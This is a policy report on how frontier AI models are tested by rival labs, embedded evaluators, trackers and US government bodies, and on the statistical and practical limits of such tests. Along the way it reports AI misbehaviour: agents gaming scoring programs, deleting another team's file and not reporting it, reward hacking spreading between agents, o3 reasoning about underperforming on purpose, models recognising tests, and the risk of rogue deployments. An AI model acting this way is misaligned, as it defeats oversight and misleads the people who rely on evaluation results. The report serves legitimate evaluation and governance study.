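Developers could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's explanation that no single team could explore all the useful ways to design such tests. Rivals have the necessary skill and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to learn from an unreleased product. Two companies that review each other regularly might also come to prefer mild reviews. The work grows quickly with membership, from six reviews for three developers to test all the others to 30 reviews for six developers. Mutual testing is therefore better suited to occasional checks and sharing ideas than to reviewing every release.

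A central body could give every model the same tests and keep the questions secret. Each developer would have to trust only one outsider with its secrets. But a mistake in the body's method would affect every result. It would also need enough computers and specialists to handle several releases at once. CAISI already evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

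The third option is to accredit outside organisations and have them test to a common method. This would spread the work and let specialists test what they know best, such as virology or deception. But developers could shop around for the most lenient assessor, especially if the method were loosely written. Little of the necessary structure exists yet. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that most of what the system depended on, including measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions, had yet to be built.

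SAFA's planners were reportedly considering the second and third options, in which SAFA would accredit outside assessors and perhaps also run tests itself. In their summaries, 李 and 金融界 mention no plan for developers to test each other. Hassabis also combined the two options, with a central body writing the tests and third-party auditors helping to carry out assessments.

Accrediting outside firms looks like the more practical starting point for SAFA, because several capable assessors already work with the companies. A central team could then run the tests that most need secrecy.

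### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Some outside assessors already have more access than Hassabis's procedure would require. In September 2026 Amodei pledged ongoing, employee-like access for a team of outside evaluators, who would check training processes and safety commitments as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

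Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

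In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

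In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster, so readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

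Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the categories it announced in October. This may be because the work began on 12 August, two months before that announcement. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms let METR publish more.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that disclosing the redacted material would have harmed the company without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. The pace of research is harder to report on publicly because the best evidence about it is also valuable to competitors.

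Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic chose METR and could end its access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The arrangement can still reveal facts that outsiders would otherwise never learn, but METR can't force Anthropic to act on them.

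### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a separate subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
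| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR sets priorities within the agreed run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

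These assessors will see things that a test of the finished product can't reveal. Their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible researchers, according to OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Each assessor's access depends on its task.

The agreement restricts what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*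 (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full findings go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

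Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

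OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards is a fair point, and SAFA could address it by defining a minimum level of access. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to grant the access Altman had promised.

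### Models that stay inside the company

If the developer of the hypothetical model had kept it for its own researchers instead of planning to sell it, there would have been no release date and so no review under Hassabis's timetable. Yet an internal model may have access to the company's code, computers and training process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that such a model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor. It adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoints, so testing those could not have caught it.

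An alternative is to test companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they are about to release. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public version.

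OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta took part, so Meta accepted this kind of scrutiny even though Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a standards body. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises the main conclusion, which is that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own. This finding is about what could happen, and it depends partly on weaknesses in the companies' procedures, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

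The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework requires the company to conduct its own safety review before a large internal rollout of a model that has reached certain capability thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Hassabis's procedure could use the same trigger to start outside testing.

Even if outside testers can examine a company's internal models, the public may not learn the results. Transluce can examine at least one of OpenAI's internal models, but under its agreement it cannot publish results about any model that OpenAI hasn't released. SAFA would reportedly support testing before "deployment", but its planners have not publicly said whether that includes use by a company's own staff.

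## How much can such tests show?

A test shows what a model did in the situations the testers set up. Predicting what it will do for millions of users requires assuming that the users' situations resemble the test. Three recent studies show how much this limits the results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, a security company put the same scenarios to 20 models, and a group of researchers watched 153 novices work in a real biology laboratory.

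### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interrupted the tests.

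| Area | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Tried to talk models out of their operator's instructions, for example to reveal a password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had a perfect score of 1.000 on the password test |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3, o4-mini and the Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
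| False statements | Asked factual questions with web browsing switched off | The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | Ran 13 scenarios 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

The scores need careful interpretation. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they attempted one, so which did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the jailbreak test, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had marked some polite refusals as failures.

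OpenAI developed almost all of the scheming scenarios by looking for faults in its own smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A scenario built to catch one model's faults may miss another's, so the small difference in results between the two companies' models is weak evidence that they were equally safe.

Anthropic's half covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most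 measures. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at resisting conflicting instructions. Each company published results that favored its rival, which is some evidence that competitors can test each other honestly.

OpenAI said its reasoning models had held up in tests it hadn't written, and that Anthropic had found weaknesses OpenAI was already working on, such as sycophancy. OpenAI valued the less familiar scenarios, including one on whistleblowing. It also said shared testing software and more standardisation would make another round easier, which is work a standards body could do.

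The exercise could reveal faults that a developer had missed, but not how often those faults occur in ordinary use. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because the scenarios were deliberately difficult and the two companies did not know each other's models equally well. The exercise also could not delay a release, since all the models were already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results, and the tested models are now several generations old.

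### Gray Swan puts the same scenarios to every model

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, is better suited to comparing developers. Its cheating test gives each model the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

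Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario and averages the 25 figures. The results ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
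| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Since the models were tested under the same conditions, a gap as large as that between 4.1% and 62.8% almost certainly reflects a real difference between them. Small gaps are much less certain. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the best Gemini 4 model's score of 8.0% also has a margin of error, so a new set of scenarios might reverse their order. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a good score for one model is weak evidence that the same developer's next model will do well.

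The tracker doesn't show how often an agent will cheat on a particular customer's work. Its average weights every scenario equally, but a real business might meet one kind of task every day and another never. The tracker is also a poor guide to safety in general. In its test of hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, so a shared body that relied on its work would have to consider that interest.

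### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Neither of these designs measures what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that investigated this. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

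The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

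Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models don't have a very large effect on novices' performance, and weak evidence that they help a little.

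*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. The effect was probably smaller in the laboratory trial because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the judgment to notice a bad answer. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

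Random assignment makes a trial like this the best of the three designs for establishing that AI caused a difference, but it is also the slowest. Eight weeks of laboratory work would not fit into the review of up to 30 days that Hassabis proposed, so a shared body would have to run such trials separately and use the results to interpret quicker tests. The industry can help pay for these trials. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund this one and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

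### What a clean record is worth

If a model's true failure rate is *p* and test runs are independent, the chance that it never fails in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the bound *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

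| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures possible in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column gives the expected number of failures if the true rate is as high as the bound. The actual number could be much lower, even zero, but the test alone can't establish that. OpenAI ran each of its scheming scenarios 100 times, so a model that never schemed in one of them could still have a true scheming rate of up to 3% in that scenario.

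Three thousand clean trials may be enough for a failure that would be tolerable even if it happened 10,000 times, such as a clumsy answer. They are far too few for serious help with a biological weapon, and no tester is likely to run 30 million trials by hand. Evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, even with its safeguards removed, is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the safeguards working every time.

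The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents are tested alone but used in teams. In experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest.

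A model might pass 3,000 trials in which it works alone, which would give an upper bound of 10,000 failures in ten million uses. But if 1% of those uses place it next to a cheating agent, and it then cheats 44% of the time, those uses would produce 44,000 failures. The bound would be too low, despite correct arithmetic, because the testers sampled only solitary work.

Attackers also violate the assumption, because they look for situations in which a model fails. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, people broke through the safeguards of the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker who learns from each failure would probably need fewer attempts.

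### Models that recognise a test

When a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested, the results don't represent how it behaves outside tests, and the testers may not be able to tell. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. The share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* cautions that the models may have become better at recognising evaluations, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use. Apollo Research reported that the models' awareness of their situation increased with training.

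Reading a model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it has recognised a test. In 2026 Anthropic found signs that the model had recognised some of its simulated deployments as tests. It therefore took its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being tested, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence for interpreting GPT-5's behavior.

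A shared body could fix that inequality by requiring the same access from every developer. It could also pay for more realistic scenarios, perhaps based on records of real use. But it couldn't rule out that a model had detected the test, and a standard test used for years might become easier to recognise.

### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. METR's short time with o3 in 2025 is one example. Another comes from OpenAI's part of the exchange with Anthropic, in which models had to act as a maths tutor and resist students' attempts to get the answers. When OpenAI put the instructions in a separate channel for software developers, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. OpenAI left this channel out of the main comparison because the Claude models had no equivalent, which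 made the comparison fairer but lowered the scores of OpenAI's models.

Sometimes the model itself deliberately underperforms. In one of OpenAI's scheming scenarios, o3 had evidence that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge, and it reasoned about getting some questions wrong on purpose.

In the laboratory trial, participants got less help from AI partly because of how they used it. Of those who had AI, 40% never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging what they saw. Participants also struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models. Yet people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better-trained users or better tools might achieve more.

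A shared body could substantially reduce this source of error. It could set a minimum for the tools and computing power the model gets in every test, and for the time specialists spend on it. Developers could also pool what they know about how to get the best performance from their models. Even so, a low score would be evidence only about the methods people had tried so far, and someone might find a better one a month after release.

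### Leaked and saturated benchmarks

If an agent can find the answers to a capability test, the test measures its ability to find them. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Some agents obtained information on these problems that they wouldn't have in realistic work. Human reviewers checked the cases of cheating NIST had detected, but NIST said it might have missed others.

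The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a flaw in a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. Cheating in these cybersecurity tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model seems to have completed an attack that it bypassed.

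A test is saturated when models reach the top of its scale. The 2025 password test could not distinguish between Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 because all three had perfect scores. By December 2026, even very hard tests were saturating quickly. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date, without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. These results are strong evidence of what the two models can do, but the test will be less useful for telling whether their successors are more capable.

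A shared body could probably reduce this source of error more than the other three. Hassabis proposes held-out questions and frequent updates to counter both leaks and saturation, and Gray Swan already keeps its questions private. NIST also calls for evaluators to standardise their methods of finding and preventing cheating. One such method, from Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), is to plant known shortcuts in the tasks and have software record whether the agent takes one, since people and AI judges can both miss a cheat. This reliably detects use of the planted shortcuts, but a capable agent may still find one that nobody planted.

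### Models that change after testing

A test result applies to the model version tested, with the safeguards it had at the time. Developers can release new versions before a study is finished. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only on days 28 and 35 of 39. The trial therefore mostly measured older models. Turnover was faster in 2026. Gray Swan's five newest model reports cover models from just two developers, and all are dated between 10 and 18 November.

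Testers also often examine something other than the product the public gets. Souly and colleagues tested, among other models, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so their findings apply to the released model only as far as the two versions match. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the cyber safeguards switched off, and notes that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Such tests can't show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and a developer can strengthen or weaken the safeguards later without retraining the model.

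A shared body could require developers to record exactly which version of a model testers examined, and to report major changes to the model or its safeguards. It could then decide whether to repeat a test. This would catch many of the changes that companies make themselves, if they reported them honestly, but not the changes that users make to open-weight models.

An agent's behavior can also change because of what it sees while working, even if the underlying model stays the same. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A customer who connects many agents to a shared record could create the same conditions without telling the developer, and retesting only new versions of the model would miss the resulting change.

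## How would industry testing fit with government testing?

The US government already tests frontier models before release, but only when developers agree. CAISI has done so since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further review, which focuses on hacking ability and lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models it covers. An industry body such as SAFA would have to accommodate both CAISI's testing and the new review, whose rules the White House has kept secret.

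### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The office kept testing models, as Axios noted, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

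NIST (2025) announced that the renamed office would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing. The office has no power to regulate.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. The role stated on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the office's published work carries the older name.

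The office's leadership has been less steady than its role. In April 2026 the administration reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. The office's present budget and headcount are unclear. An unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, puts its initial budget at $10 million in March 2024, roughly three times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

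### What CAISI has tested

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but did not name Meta.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the main risks covered.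 On paper, CAISI already has much of the access that Hassabis's cyber and biological tests would need.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, but the public has seen only a few. Under its old name, the office tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, jointly with its British counterpart. NIST's list of the office's work for 2025 and 2026 names only Chinese models individually: several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them and had no American trade secrets to protect. Its published record is therefore good evidence that it can assess a finished open-weight model, but provides little evidence of how well it tests American models before release.

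In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put Trump's new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that its public findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe systems. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the story appeared, so the pause either ended quickly or never applied to Chinese models.

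CAISI also writes guidance, which is the part of its work closest to SAFA's. One publication covers the statistics of model evaluations, and another sets out how companies should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. A draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. SAFA's planners also want to write common test methods and rules for reporting incidents, so the two bodies could duplicate each other's work even if SAFA ran no tests.

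### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It deals mostly with defending government computers and critical infrastructure, but one section covers frontier models.

A "covered frontier model" is one whose advanced cyber capabilities reach a threshold. The benchmarks behind the threshold are classified, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer without that information has to ask whether its model is covered. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that was exceptional at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

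| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA (for the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (for Homeland Security) |
| Advise on the design | The National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and NIST (for the Commerce Department) |
| Decide whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA and others in the Department of War |
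| Choose the "trusted partners" who get early access | Developers and the government together |

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department advises on the design but is not among the officials the NSA director consults about a particular model. Its advisory role was added after a May draft that left Commerce out, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects that reviews under the order may still build on CAISI's evaluations.

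A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days. Hassabis proposed the same maximum, but his period ends when the model is released. The order's period ends when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which might be weeks before the public gets it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Thirty days is closer to what industry asked for, but it gives testers less time to draw out a model's abilities, which is slow work.

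By its own terms, the order does not authorize any compulsory licence or clearance, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company worried that officials might keep its model too long or leak its secrets would need a separate contract to protect itself.

### The secret framework

Officials then had 60 days to turn the order into a working procedure. At the start of July the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who should get new models at home and abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI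 safety tests, White House official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about White House meetings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. "National security risks" could include biology as well as hacking, so the framework may be broader than the order. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. Several officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

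Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over model versions as close to release as possible. The tested model is then more likely to match the product, but the government tests it late in development. Embedded assessors such as Apollo Research can examine checkpoints from much earlier in training.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they object that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. However, several smaller companies joined Meta,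 Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy. The government responded with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved.

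The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it is not known to have been published since. There is a good case for keeping the test questions classified, because they could show attackers what to try and developers what to train for. The case is much weaker for the definitions, the timetable and the list of reviewers, because companies need these to plan a release.

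The secrecy also affects SAFA. Reuters and The Information reported that the White House had invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to the August briefing. If all three went, SAFA's founders know roughly what the government wants, but some companies that might join later do not.

### How the reviews of particular models went

The government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls in June, the same month that an order disclaimed any licensing power. Forlini writes that the controls effectively took the models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company could make them available. OpenAI had an easier time, working closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

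These cases show that the government can delay a model even though it has no general power to demand a review. They also help explain why companies volunteer. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

They reveal much less about the quality of the tests, because Forlini's account includes no scores, methods or pass marks for any of the three reviews. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous than GPT-5.6, Anthropic may have had worse relations with the administration, or officials may have learned from the first case. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what the testers found.

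By late June the administration had changed its vetting plans so often that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the inconsistency on contradictory impulses within the administration, cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests. The contradictory impulses are easy to document. Within three months the administration replaced CAISI's director after four days, cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, and forced restrictions on two models while promising a voluntary system.

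The complaint about technical depth is harder to assess from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure premises and relevant staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Another review would take time, though, and the order allows only 30 days. The paper identifies a real weakness in the design but doesn't show that the NSA has misjudged a model.

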